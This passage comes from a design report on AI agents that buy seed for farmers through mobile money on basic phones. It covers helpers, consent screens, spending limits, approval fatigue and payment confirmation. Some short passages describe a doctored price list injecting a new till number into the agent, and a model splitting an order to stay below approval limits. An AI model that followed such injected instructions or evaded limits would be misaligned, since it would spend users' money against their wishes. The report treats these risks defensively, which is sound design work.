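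Users were more careful with PINs. One Kenyan sent a brother to make a deposit because deposits, unlike withdrawals, did not require the PIN, and a brother who had the PIN might "withdraw everything". Other owners introduced the person collecting their money to the cash agent beforehand, or vouched for that person by phone. Some people who could not use the menus withdrew their whole balance because they could count banknotes.

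Identity checks were also loose. Kenya required customers to show an ID card for each transaction, but 20 of the 36 relied on a cash agent who knew them, 19 gave only an ID number, and 12 used another person's ID. Almost nobody in Tanzania mentioned these practices, but Tanzania did not have the same rule, and the interviewers there skipped the questions about it.

When asked why they departed from the official procedure in these and other ways, 48 of the 72 users mentioned convenience or saving time, 36 mentioned fees, 32 mentioned worry about who might be watching their transactions, and 31 mentioned trouble with menus or typing. Users could give several reasons. The sample is too small to show how common each practice is, and people may have under-reported practices they knew were against the rules.

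The name on a SIM card's registration also doesn't reliably show who is using it. Sowon and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 18% of SIM cards in low- and middle-income countries are registered to someone other than the user, usually because the user has no ID. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (Luhanga, Sowon and colleagues, 2023) describes a refugee in Kenya who borrowed another person's ID because SIM cards registered with refugee IDs could not use mobile money. Other participants wanted anonymity or had inherited a relative's card. An agent that required the user's name to match the registration would lock these people out of their own money.

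### Sending someone without handing over the phone

A later project, *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues, 2024), tried to make delegation official. It involved 32 users and 15 cash agents in Nairobi in March 2024. PIN sharing was more prominent in these interviews. Most users who sent someone to a cash agent gave that person either the phone and PIN or other details, such as an ID card or the confirmation message. One user changed their PIN after the collector returned with the money.

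The team first redesigned the ordinary withdrawal. On a basic phone, the user starts the transaction and receives a call that checks their voice. They enter the amount and the cash agent's number, read a summary and confirm with their PIN. The provider then texts a short-lived code to both the user and the cash agent. If the codes and amounts match, the cash agent hands over the money without seeing the user's ID card, name or phone number.

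The delegated version splits the work between two phones:

1. The owner passes the voice check and sets up the withdrawal.
2. The owner enters the phone number of the person who will collect the cash.
3. The collector goes to a cash agent, enters the cash agent's number on their own phone and selects the waiting withdrawal.
4. The collector confirms with their own PIN.
5. The provider sends a code to the collector and the cash agent, who compare the two before the cash changes hands.
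6. The owner receives a notice that the collection is complete, and pays the only fee.

Users tried these steps on paper screens while a researcher acted as the phone. Each user made a withdrawal the current way, then the new way, and then went through a delegated withdrawal as both owner and collector. The cash agents watched a demonstration. The comparison was based on what people said during and after the tasks.

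Most users said they would choose the new protocols, and almost all liked keeping their details from the cash agent. About half found the new way of sending someone to collect cash more convenient. But about half also said they would still need to trust the collector, who ends up holding the cash.

This evidence for the design is encouraging, but it comes from role-play. No real money was at stake, everybody did the tasks in the same order, and some users lost track of which role they were playing. Nobody acted out the existing ways of sending a collector, so users could only compare the demonstration of delegation with their memories of those methods. The collector also needs a phone and a registered account, which ruled out one participant's teenage child. The researchers screened users for reading ability and excluded one person, so the study provides little evidence about people who cannot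 read.

### Four choices and a controlling spouse

In a delegated withdrawal, the collector never needs the owner's PIN, a feature that an AI agent could copy. Together with the habits that users described, this feature suggests four design choices that no one appears to have tried on an AI agent.

To test them, suppose the farmer is a woman whose husband controls the household's only phone and knows her PIN. Her account may hold the only money that is hers, and he can take it.

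Separate permission lets the farmer name a helper, who then texts the agent from their own number and approves payments with their own PIN. The agent can limit the helper to buying seed from Tumaini Seeds until the end of the month, for example, and keep the farmer's balance and past conversations private. For an honest son with a phone, this is much safer than sharing a PIN. It doesn't stop the husband, who can pose as his wife and so has no reason to register as a helper. He might even register an accomplice as her helper while posing as her, so the service should confirm any new helper with the owner in person and in private.

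A lower limit for helpers caps how much a dishonest helper can take. The husband would again avoid this limit by acting as the owner. A modest weekly limit on the whole account would restrain him if nobody could raise it from the phone alone. He could still take the full amount every week, and his wife would face the same limit when she needed money for a hospital bill.

A private notice tells the owner what a helper has done. Some of the Nairobi users already checked their accounts after sending someone, and a notice would save them the effort. But a helper who is holding the phone can delete the notice, so the service should send another after the helper has probably gone. In the one-phone household, any text goes to the husband and may reveal a purchase that his wife wanted to keep quiet. She needs a channel outside the house, such as a sister's number or a line she can call from a borrowed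 phone using a secret phrase. Her husband might punish her for having one, so the service should offer this channel only in private, never switch it on by default, and never mention it in messages to the shared phone.

Voice access lets people who cannot read give an instruction themselves and hear the payee and amount read back, instead of relying on a helper to read the screen. CGAP's *8 Lessons from Using a Messaging Platform to Support Digital Payments* recommends offering a choice of voice or text, after a trial with Ugandan sunflower farmers found no clear preference for either. That service sent fixed SMS menus, not answers from a language model. Voice helps protect against a helper who deliberately misreads the screen, but a husband can still listen to the call or make it himself. The agent should not treat a man's voice on a woman's account as proof of abuse, since the caller could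 be her son, or a man who registered his SIM card with a female cousin's ID.

An AI agent could also make the husband's control worse. Conventional menus show him a balance and perhaps a few recent payments, whereas an agent with a memory could answer "What has she been asking about?" The answer might be sensitive. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), women in Pakistan said they could ask a WhatsApp chatbot questions about menstruation that they would not dare to ask relatives. On a shared phone, the agent should not repeat or summarise conversations about health or family, even for someone who enters the correct PIN.

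None of the four choices protects the farmer while her husband has both the phone and the PIN. The account limit reduces her losses, and a channel outside the house may help her discover them. For more protection, she needs her own phone or SIM card, or someone at the provider who can freeze the account when she asks in private. A builder should tell users and inspectors plainly that the agent cannot detect this kind of abuse.

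### Whom strict checks would shut out

Requiring every owner to use the agent alone would be simpler, but it would probably exclude many of the people whom an agent that understands plain language might help most. In the Kagera survey, about 37% of households used USSD but needed at least occasional help, and another 32% did not use it at all. Women and older people were less likely to use it.

Strict rules also tend to make people get help in ways the service can't see. People still sent relatives or used borrowed cards despite Kenya's ID requirement, which encouraged cash agents to make exceptions for customers they knew. If an AI agent offered no official way to have a helper, many owners would probably share the PIN instead. The helper would then have full access to the account, and the service would have no record of the helper.

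Loose checks can also harm account owners. One Tanzanian user told Sowon and colleagues that somebody had withdrawn money from their account, and believed an ID check would have prevented it. Mobile money terms seldom protect users from such losses, so the owner would probably lose the money when a service is too lenient.

The better compromise is to have strict checks on changes that give somebody more power over the account, and lighter ones on small, familiar payments. A helper could ask about pests or seed prices without any check. They could also prepare a small order from a dealer the farmer has used before, which the farmer would approve by PIN after hearing the details read aloud. The farmer would have to take part directly, in person if necessary, to name a new helper, raise a limit or pay a large sum to a stranger. The SIM-change checks described earlier would apply to the helper's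 number as well as the farmer's.

Even this would exclude some people, such as a teenager who has no phone and so could not become a registered helper, or a farmer who lives too far from a shop to register anyone. For them, the service could offer a paper form through visiting staff, or a helper's code that works on the farmer's own phone but allows only small payments. The code is less secure than a second phone, because the helper can see the farmer's messages, but it is safer than sharing the farmer's PIN.

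## Getting permission and setting limits

An agent that has verified it is dealing with the farmer or a registered helper still needs permission to act. Before the agent spends anything, the farmer has to understand what it can do, whom it acts for, how much it may spend, how to stop it, when the permission ends and what the service costs. The farmer needs to know whom the agent acts for because some AI phone lines, such as VoiceAgent, work for a business rather than the caller.

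A smartphone app can show all six facts on one page, but a USSD screen holds only 182 characters, so the farmer has to read them one or two at a time.

### A sign-up in six screens

Jembe is an invented service that buys seed for farmers. In the possible sign-up below, each line break appears as a space and counts as one character.

| Screen | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What, and for whom | Jembe is a computer program. It can pay seed shops for you from your mobile money. It works for you, not the shop. 1 Next 2 Stop | 128 |
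| 2. How much | Without asking, it may pay Tumaini Seeds up to KSh 250 a time, 500 a day, 2,000 in all. For anything else it asks first. 1 Next 2 Lower 3 Stop | 142 |
| 3. Until when | This permission ends on 31 March 2027. Jembe must ask you again after that. 1 Next 2 Choose an earlier date 3 Stop | 114 |
| 4. Cost | Jembe adds KSh 3 to each payment. Seed at 200 costs you 200 + 3. The fee counts towards your limits. 1 Next 2 Stop | 114 |
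| 5. How to stop | To stop Jembe at any time, dial `*123*9#`. It costs nothing. You do not have to give a reason. 1 Continue to PIN 2 Stop now | 121 |
| 6. PIN prompt | Let Jembe pay Tumaini Seeds without asking: KSh 250 a time, 500 a day, 2,000 in all, to 31 Mar 2027. Fee 3 each. To stop: `*123*9#`. Enter PIN to agree or 0 to refuse. | 165 |

Jembe writes the first five screens, and the mobile money provider writes the sixth, which is the PIN prompt. The provider fills in the prompt from the limits it will enforce, so a farmer who was misled by Jembe's screens has a chance to notice. This design only works if the provider can store the farmer's permission and reject payments outside it.

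USSD leaves no record on the phone, so the provider should then send the terms by SMS. The text of the sixth screen fits in one message, at 134 characters, if it is reworded to begin "You let Jembe pay" and the line about the PIN is removed.

Each of the six screens is longer than 80 characters, the limit for a script that needs 16-bit encoding. Text of the same length in Amharic, which uses such a script, would need at least 13 screens, and the session might close before a slow reader reached the end. The server should save the farmer's place and never treat a dropped session as agreement. For someone who cannot read, a voice call can cover the same six facts, and the provider would still send the PIN prompt.

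### How borrowers treat terms on a small screen

Nobody appears to have tested a sign-up like this for an AI agent. The closest evidence concerns small loans that people take out by phone, where customers also agree to terms on a tiny screen and bear the consequences later if they misunderstood them.

CGAP, a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, ran experiments in Kenya with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics and Jumo, a company that offers loans over mobile money. CGAP's *Finding “Win-Win” in Digitally-Delivered Consumer Credit* describes a loan the partners invented, called Top Cash. In the laboratory, participants had to borrow before they could earn real money by doing simple computer tasks. Busara's *Promoting effective disclosure of digital credit products* reports a sample of 400 people.

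One experiment compared two loan menus. The ordinary menu listed "View T&C's" beside "Request a loan", so borrowers could skip the terms. The other stopped borrowers until they chose either to view the terms or to proceed to the loan. The share who viewed the terms rose from 9.5% to 23.8% by CGAP's figures, or from 8% to 24% by Busara's.

People who choose to read loan terms may already be more careful borrowers. To test the effect of reading itself, Busara recruited a new sample and randomly assigned some people to view the terms before borrowing, while the others had no access to them. CGAP reports that viewing the terms cut late repayment by 7 percentage points, while Busara calls the rate only "slightly lower". Neither account gives a margin of error.

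A simpler change had a larger effect. Showing the loan charge separately reduced defaults from 29.1% to 20%. CGAP's *Cases on Transparency in DFS* reproduces the two screens, which read "Repay 228 in 45 sec" and "Repay 200 + 28 in 45 sec". Although this was a game with loans lasting 45 seconds, CGAP reports that Jumo adopted the clearer display in its messages to real borrowers. Jembe's fourth screen uses the same format.

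The partners also made real, interest-free loans by mobile money for one week to test reminders rather than terms. Borrowers reminded in the evening were 8% more likely to repay than those reminded in the morning. Messages about the benefits of repaying made men more likely to repay but women less likely, so a builder cannot assume that wording tested on one group will suit another.

A later trial in Malawi gives less reason to rely on explanations. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson studied a mobile loan whose borrowers mostly did not know its terms, repaid late and paid heavy fees. They gave a randomly chosen group a short lesson by phone. People in that group learned more about the loan but did not repay on time more often. They also borrowed slightly more, which made them more likely to default at some point. In *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, Robinson, Park and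 Blumenstock (2022) also found very high demand for such loans among customers who often did not understand them.

The Malawian lender's official terms were also wrong about the late fee. J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi* reports that they gave a fee of 2.5% every 15 days, but borrowers actually paid 12.5% after the first 15 days and another 10% after the next 15. The phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention late fees. A permission screen could go wrong in the same way if one team writes the text and another sets the limits in the payment software, so the text and the limits should both come from a single stored record.

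Forcing people to choose is worth doing, but about three-quarters of the Kenyan borrowers still skipped the terms. Jembe's screens are harder to skip, though a farmer can press 1 five times without reading them. The limits therefore have to protect people who never read or understood them.

### Asking every time, or once in advance

A service can ask the farmer to confirm every payment, or it can ask once for a standing permission that lets the agent act later within stated limits. The limits can apply to the amount, the payee or both.

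| Permission | Questions the farmer must answer | Most that can go without a question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every payment | One per payment | Nothing | The farmer approves without reading |
| Limits on amount, any payee | None within the limits | The total limit | Money goes to a stranger |
| Named payees, no limit on amount | None for those payees | The whole balance | Wrong amounts and duplicate orders |
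| Named payees and limits on amount | None within both | The total limit, to known payees | Small errors with a familiar shop |

Restricting payees protects better against prompt injection, while limiting the amount protects better against mistakes such as ordering ten bags instead of one. If a doctored price list directs the agent to a new till number, the provider can refuse the payment because the number is not on the farmer's list, even if the model follows the false instruction. The farmer should add payees by PIN, and the agent should not be able to edit the list. Jembe uses both restrictions, and the farmer confirms the 1,500 shillings for maize seed separately.

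A payment under a standing permission goes through without a PIN prompt, so the provider, or at least the conventional payment software, must enforce the limits. Written instructions to the language model are not enough, because the model may misread them.

### India's recurring payments and AI pilots

India has the most detailed rules on standing permission for payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) took effect on 21 April 2026 and replaced eight earlier circulars on recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI. The rules cover most of what Jembe's screens have to convey, although the bank did not write them for AI agents.

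To register a permission, called an e-mandate, the customer completes an extra identity check, such as a PIN or one-time code. Every e-mandate has an end date, which the customer can change. If the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum for each payment. At least 24 hours before each payment, the bank or other account issuer sends a notice, by SMS if the customer chooses, with the merchant, amount, time and reason. The customer can refuse that payment or cancel the whole e-mandate. The issuer is not allowed to charge for e-mandates.

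After the first payment, amounts up to 15,000 rupees need no further identity check. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.

A day's notice works for a subscription, but it is too slow for a farmer who wants to buy seed this afternoon. The rules also don't limit how many payments an e-mandate can allow in a day. The section on amounts has "velocity check" in its heading but sets only per-transaction limits. Other spending limits the customer has set don't apply to e-mandate payments, so any daily cap has to be part of the e-mandate.

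The rules for UPI Circle come closer to what an agent needs. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to another person or a device, and in October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, extended it to connected devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) lists the limits: 5,000 rupees per payment, 15,000 a month for each device, and 5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. Payments can go only to merchants in India. Three maximum payments use up a device's monthly limit, so an error cannot repeat for long. But an account holder can link five devices, which together could spend 75,000 rupees a month.

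The day after NPCI issued those rules, Razorpay (2025), an Indian payments company, announced a pilot with NPCI and OpenAI. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part, and PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* described the service as a private beta. In Razorpay's example, a ChatGPT user asks for ingredients from the grocer BigBasket to make a Thai curry for four. The agent searches the catalogue, shows the options and places the order after the user confirms once. Razorpay promised real-time tracking and instant cancellation.

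The pilot combined UPI Circle with Reserve Pay, which sets money aside for several later payments. According to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), banks limit the reserved sum to about $105 for up to 90 days. A mobile money provider could offer something similar by letting the farmer move 2,000 shillings into a separate purse for the agent. Even if every other limit failed, the agent could not spend more than the purse held. The farmer would also find one sum of money easier to understand than three limits.

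The partners do not appear to have published results from the pilot or announced a full launch, and Forkast was writing about it in the past tense by September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments Without Approval* (2026) reported that NPCI had by then prepared a broader system, the Unified Agent Protocol, to let AI agents make small UPI payments without approval each time. NPCI had planned to launch it on 10 September but postponed the launch the night before because the Reserve Bank had not cleared it. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), work on user protection and liability was expected to take a few more months.

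Pine Labs already runs a private scheme, the P3P protocol, which it launched in June 2026 with the promise that "the consumer authorises once, upfront". Its first customer was Gullak, a digital gold platform whose users can have an agent buy when gold reaches a target price, according to *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports that, at an industry event on 27 October, speakers from Visa, Juspay and Amazon Pay called for clear rules on authorisation, authentication and liability in agent payments.

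None of these AI schemes was designed for basic phones, but their limits would work on any handset, and the likely disputes would be the same. Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things* predicts that customers will argue that a payment exceeded the permission they gave or did not match what they wanted. The provider should therefore record the exact text of each permission, when the customer agreed to it, and every later change.

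### When a payment is worth a question

Jembe's limit of 250 shillings comes from comparing the cost of asking the user with the loss that asking might prevent. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, d the share of wrong payments that the user would catch if asked, L the loss from a wrong payment, and c the cost of asking, including messages and a value for the user's time.

- Expected cost without asking: p × L
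- Expected cost with asking: p × (1 − d) × L + c

Asking saves p × d × L and costs c, so the agent should ask when p × d × L exceeds c. Suppose that 1% of payments are wrong, users catch 80% of the wrong ones, and asking costs 2 shillings. The threshold is then:

L = 2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 250 shillings

For the 1,500-shilling seed payment, asking saves an average of 12 shillings and costs 2. For a 100-shilling packet of vegetable seed, it saves only 0.8 shillings, so the agent should go ahead. These inputs are assumptions, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

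| Situation | p | d | c | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1% | 80% | KSh 2 | KSh 250 |
| New payee, more likely to be wrong | 5% | 80% | KSh 2 | KSh 50 |
| Very accurate agent | 0.1% | 80% | KSh 2 | KSh 2,500 |
| User who barely reads the question | 1% | 20% | KSh 2 | KSh 1,000 |
| Question that takes several paid texts | 1% | 80% | KSh 10 | KSh 1,250 |

A builder can estimate p from disputed payments and test purchases, but L is harder to estimate. The loss is less than the amount paid if the provider can recover the money within minutes, but far greater if a wrong payment means that the farmer misses planting. A shilling also matters more to someone with 300 in the account than to someone with 30,000, so the user should always be able to choose a lower limit.

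The formula treats each payment separately, which leaves a serious gap. A thief who knows the threshold can stay at or below it, and a faulty agent can repeat a small mistake. Twenty payments of 250 shillings would total 5,000 shillings without triggering a request for approval. A model might also split the 1,500-shilling order into seven small payments to complete the task.

If one fault caused all twenty payments, 5,000 shillings are at stake. Under the same assumptions, a question would save an average of 40 shillings and still cost 2. A daily cap of 500 shillings would trigger that question at the third payment. The provider should count spending over the previous 24 hours instead of resetting the total at midnight, or a thief could take 500 shillings just before midnight and another 500 just after. It should also keep one total across texts, menus and calls.

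A daily cap alone would let the agent spend 15,000 shillings over 30 days, ten times the price of the farmer's maize seed, so Jembe's second screen also includes a total limit of 2,000 shillings. Once the agent has spent that amount, the farmer decides whether to grant more.

Whatever the amount, the agent should ask for permission again when the current permission expires, the fee rises, Tumaini Seeds changes its till number, or an update lets the agent do something the sign-up did not describe. It should never treat silence as renewal. After a SIM change, it should suspend the standing permission until the user passes the checks described earlier.

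### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumed that users catch 80% of wrong payments, but that share depends partly on how often the agent asks. Someone who has approved fifty correct payments in a row may approve the next without reading it. If the share fell to 20%, asking about the 1,500-shilling seed payment would save an average of 3 shillings instead of 12. Needless questions about small purchases can therefore make users less likely to catch a mistake in a large one.

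Evidence of approval fatigue from 2026 comes largely from computer and coding agents, whose users work at a full screen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions. A single coding task can trigger dozens of requests. Wang and colleagues argue that people start to approve automatically, or click "always allow", a choice that widens the agent's permissions and that they seldom reverse. They compare this to browser warnings. Earlier research found that users clicked through more than 90% of one type. The paper did not measure fatigue in agent users.

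*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. It describes users who respond to frequent permission requests by approving everything blindly or switching the checks off. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, so they cannot show how common these responses are. The paper proposes holding an agent's changes back until the user reviews them together. In 112 routine tasks, this system needed fewer interactions with the user and had the same 99% success rate. A payment service could gather several of a farmer's small orders into one question each evening, provided the farmer could reject each order separately.

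Asking too rarely also causes trouble. For *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 human-computer interaction conference, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using agents for tasks such as travel planning and shopping. Seven disliked having to check only at the end, when one early mistake could have spoiled everything after it. But one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

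The team then built a model to determine when the agent should ask the user to check its work. It weighs the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% to 90% chance of getting each step right, but only about a 32% chance of getting all five right. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth, so the agent does the last two steps without a pause.

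Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The study had no group that approved every step, so it is better evidence against asking too late than against asking too often.

The model also minimises the user's time, not the money lost. It assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, which may be impossible after a payment to the wrong till. For a seed order, the schedule could have the agent ask which shop to use before it spends time on prices and delivery. The schedule should not remove the final confirmation of a large payment.

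Approval fatigue may develop differently on a basic phone. A farmer who buys seed twice a month sees far fewer requests than a programmer, and may read each one carefully. But each SMS reply may cost money, and the phone also receives PIN prompts for unrelated transactions. No study appears to have measured how these conditions affect users' responses to an AI agent's requests. A service can record how quickly users answer on USSD. If most of them approve within a second, they cannot have read 150 characters, and the service should ask less often about small payments.

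## Confirming an action by text or menu

The farmer's 1,500-shilling seed order is more than Jembe may spend without asking, so the farmer has to approve it. The approval should cover one sum and one shop. If the farmer agrees to pay Tumaini Seeds 1,500 shillings and the money goes to a different till, they have not consented to that payment.

### From draft to payment

A sound confirmation has five steps:

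1. The language model turns the farmer's text into a draft: till 482913, 1,500 shillings.
2. A conventional program checks the draft against the farmer's limits and any recent SIM change, and confirms that the till exists. It gives the request a number and an expiry time, then freezes the details. To change anything, the agent must start a new request.
3. The provider receives the frozen request and shows its details to the farmer in a PIN prompt.
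4. The farmer either cancels or enters the PIN, which goes straight to the provider.
5. The provider pays from the same record that it displayed, and accepts no further instructions from the agent about that payment.

Mobile money companies already use the last three steps when a shop requests a payment. Nobody appears to have published a test of all five steps with an AI agent on a basic phone.

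The second step matters because a language model may not produce the same output twice. If the agent texted the farmer a summary, waited for a yes, and only then composed the payment request, the request could differ from the summary by a digit. It could also name a different payee if a doctored price list reached the model in between.

The provider should write the prompt so that it is independent of the agent. If the model has mistaken till 771204 for Tumaini's, the agent's text would repeat the mistake, but the provider can look up who registered the till and show that name. The provider also knows the fee, and only the provider can guarantee that the text on the screen matches the ledger entry.

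The provider cannot know what the farmer wanted. If the model has changed 1,500 to 15,000, the prompt will accurately show 15,000, and only the farmer can object.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European law calls this connection between approval and payment "dynamic linking". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets it out for remote electronic payments that require two factors, such as a PIN and a SIM card. Approval produces an authentication code, and four conditions apply:

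- The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the provider accepts must match the details to which the payer originally agreed.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering at every stage. If someone replaced till 482913 with 771204 after the farmer approved the payment, the code would no longer match and the provider would have to reject it.

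A PIN alone cannot show which payment the payer approved, because the same digits approve every payment. The provider's server has to link the PIN to the payment by recording that the correct PIN arrived in response to that request and no other. This can work with a basic phone, since the European Banking Authority has explained that the payer's device does not have to compute the authentication code.

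For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the named payees. This would suit a service that collects several small orders and asks the user to confirm them all at once in the evening. But the clause on batches does not mention each payee's share, so a careful provider would also prevent those amounts from changing.

Providers may skip the two-factor check for payees on a trusted list, but the payer must pass the check to create or change the list. They may also skip it for payments of up to €30, until the running total reaches €100 or the payer has made five such payments in a row. These exemptions resemble Jembe's standing permission.

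A replacement law is close. The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps dynamic linking for remote payments and says that authentication must not depend on owning a smartphone, unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, with Parliament still to vote. According to PwC Legal, the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force.

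None of this binds a Kenyan provider, and the regulators did not write it for AI. But the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the EU has no special regime for payments that AI agents start, so the ordinary authentication rules apply. It expects disputes to be about whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. Dynamic linking covers the payee and the amount, but a service also needs an expiry time to cover the timing.

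### Four ways to approve a payment

On a basic phone, a service could accept a "YES" by SMS, a choice from the agent's own USSD menu, or a PIN. The PIN can reach the provider in two ways. The farmer can open the provider's SIM toolkit menu and type in the till number and amount the agent sent. Or the provider can push a PIN prompt to the phone with the details already filled in. Safaricom calls this prompt an STK Push.

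| Approval | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "YES" by SMS | A text came from, or appeared to come from, the farmer's number | It may arrive late or match the wrong request; anyone holding the phone can send it; a thief may fake the sender |
| USSD menu choice | Somebody with the farmer's SIM card pressed a key while the question was on the screen | Anyone holding the phone can press it; the agent's text may misdescribe the payment |
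| PIN in a SIM toolkit menu | Somebody with the SIM card and the PIN started this payment | The farmer may mistype the details, or correctly copy a wrong number from the agent |
| PIN in a pushed prompt | Somebody with the SIM card and the PIN answered this prompt | The prompt may come from a stranger, and the farmer may approve it by mistake |

The SMS or the menu choice is enough to confirm a booking that the farmer can cancel free of charge, but a payment needs the PIN. The pushed prompt suits an agent best, because the payment software sends the frozen details to the screen without anyone retyping them.

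The weakness of the provider's payment prompt is that the farmer does not start it. Sakwa K (2024), in *Unsolicited Subscription Prompts Puzzle Safaricom Customers*, reproduced one that had reached a Kenyan phone uninvited. It asked for 220 shillings for "electronet-997998", and the sender had used the account number field to advertise a loan, with the words "Loan processing fee Upto 50000 ksh". The prompt displayed the amount and payee, as it should, but it also displayed the advertisement, which nobody had checked.

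Some customers noticed that such prompts could appear while they were paying a bill. Someone expecting one PIN prompt can easily answer another. The article does not establish who sent the prompts or how many people paid.

An older trick uses a phone call. In the early days of STK Push, according to a Techish article, callers persuaded the writer's sister and aunt to enter their PINs "to confirm your details". Both lost significant sums. The provider would have recorded correct PINs entered by the account holders on their own phones, though neither woman understood that she was making a payment.

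An AI agent could make this confusion more common by teaching its users to expect prompts. The agent can help by announcing each one: "Next you will see KSh 1,500 to TUMAINI SEEDS, request 4821. Cancel anything else." The provider can do more by naming the company that asked for the payment, allowing only one open prompt per customer, blocking companies whose prompts people often cancel, and refusing to display free text from the requester. None of these measures reliably stops a persuasive caller, so the prompt has to make clear that entering the PIN sends money.

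### A good prompt and a bad one

Both prompts below would fit on one USSD screen of 182 characters.

| | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Pay KSh 1,500 to TUMAINI SEEDS, till 482913? Fee KSh 3, total KSh 1,503. Request 4821 from Jembe, ends 10:12. 0 to cancel. To pay, enter PIN: | 141 |
| Bad | Dear customer, thank you for using Jembe! Your request for maize seed is ready. Our partner shop will deliver soon. Enter PIN to confirm your details: | 150 |

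The bad prompt is longer but leaves out the amount, the payee, the fee and the way to refuse. It also presents the PIN as an identity check, as the callers in the Techish story did, so a farmer used to such prompts would be easy to rob.

In the good prompt, the amount comes first because one extra zero could cost the farmer the most. The registered name comes next because most people can recognise a shop's name but not a six-digit till number. The fee appears as a separate figure before the total, the format that reduced defaults in the Kenyan loan experiment. "0 to cancel" comes before the PIN request so that the farmer learns how to refuse before learning how to pay.

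The evidence for putting important details near the top comes from *eKichabi* (Weld, Perrier and colleagues, 2018), which describes the first pilot of a Tanzanian farm directory. This report discussed a later version of the directory in connection with helpers. In 2017, the researchers showed a prototype to 57 people in focus groups, using cheap Nokia handsets. One USSD screen had more lines than the handset could display at once, and many novices missed the text at the bottom because they forgot to scroll. A payment prompt with the fee or the cancel option in its last line would probably have the same problem.

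The good prompt leaves out the maize seed because the provider can verify the till, the name and the fee, but not what the shop has promised to deliver. The agent can describe the goods in a separate message beforehand.

For a script limited to 80 characters, the prompt has to shrink to something like "Pay KSh 1,503 (fee 3 included) to TUMAINI SEEDS? 0 cancel. PIN to pay:", which takes 70 characters in English. The till and request numbers can go on the previous screen.

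### What payee-name checks achieve

Kenya has the longest public record of showing people a payee's name before they pay. Safaricom launched this check, called Hakikisha, for its mobile money service M-Pesa in October 2015, when it was receiving an average of 12,000 calls a day from customers who wanted to reverse payments to the wrong recipient (Safaricom, 2015). According to Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* page, the check works on all handsets and covers shop and bill payments as well as transfers between people.

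The first version of Safaricom's feature had a serious flaw. It showed the recipient's name after the customer had entered the PIN, then sent the payment unless the customer dialed 1 within 15 seconds to stop it, according to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*. A Safaricom product manager said that many customers did not know what to do, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix*. Safaricom later replaced the countdown with a yes-or-no question, and the payment now goes ahead only if the customer answers yes.

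TechCabal reports that daily reversal requests have fallen from 12,000 to 4,000. Safaricom gave the first figure in 2015, before the original Hakikisha had reached all its customers. The comparison may therefore span almost ten years, in which case the redesign would not explain the whole drop. M-Pesa grew from 21.7 million to 34 million customers over that period. If the 12,000 does date from 2015, requests fell from about 553 to 118 a day per million customers, a drop of 79%. Other changes to the service could account for some of this, and people do not request a reversal after every mistake.

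Even so, the history is a strong reason to treat silence as refusal. A farmer who reads slowly, takes an incoming call or loses signal would have paid under the countdown but would keep the money under the yes-or-no version.

A name check is good at catching a mistyped number, because the wrong number usually belongs to somebody with an obviously different name. It is much less effective against deception, since a thief could register a till as "Tumaini Seed Supplies". The check can also raise a false alarm when an honest seller uses a SIM card registered by someone else, which earlier interviews in Kenya found to be fairly common. A "first payment to this till" label would help expose the thief's till, since the farmer knows whether the shop is new to them.

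Name checks also let people find out who owns a number. TechCabal found that some people start payments just for this purpose, and that Safaricom has capped such look-ups at five a day. An agent could defeat the cap if it answered "Whose number is this?" for anyone who asked, perhaps thousands of times. The agent should let the provider's prompt show the name instead of giving it out itself.

Payments are still routed by account number, not by the payee's name. Under the Council of the EU's text, a payment counts as correctly executed with regard to the payee if it followed the account number in the order. The payer's provider must make reasonable efforts to recover money sent to a wrong number, but does not have to guarantee its return. The rules will make payee-name checks mandatory 27 months after entering into force.

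### Typing errors and details that AI fills in

The request has to contain the right details before the farmer can confirm anything. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Data Collection on Mobile Phones* (Patnaik, Brunskill and Thies, 2009) reported how often six community health workers and seven hospital staff in Gujarat, India, made mistakes when they sent data by phone. They answered 11 questions about each role-played visit by a tuberculosis patient in three ways: on electronic forms, in a coded SMS that followed a printed card, and by dictating to a person who took the call.

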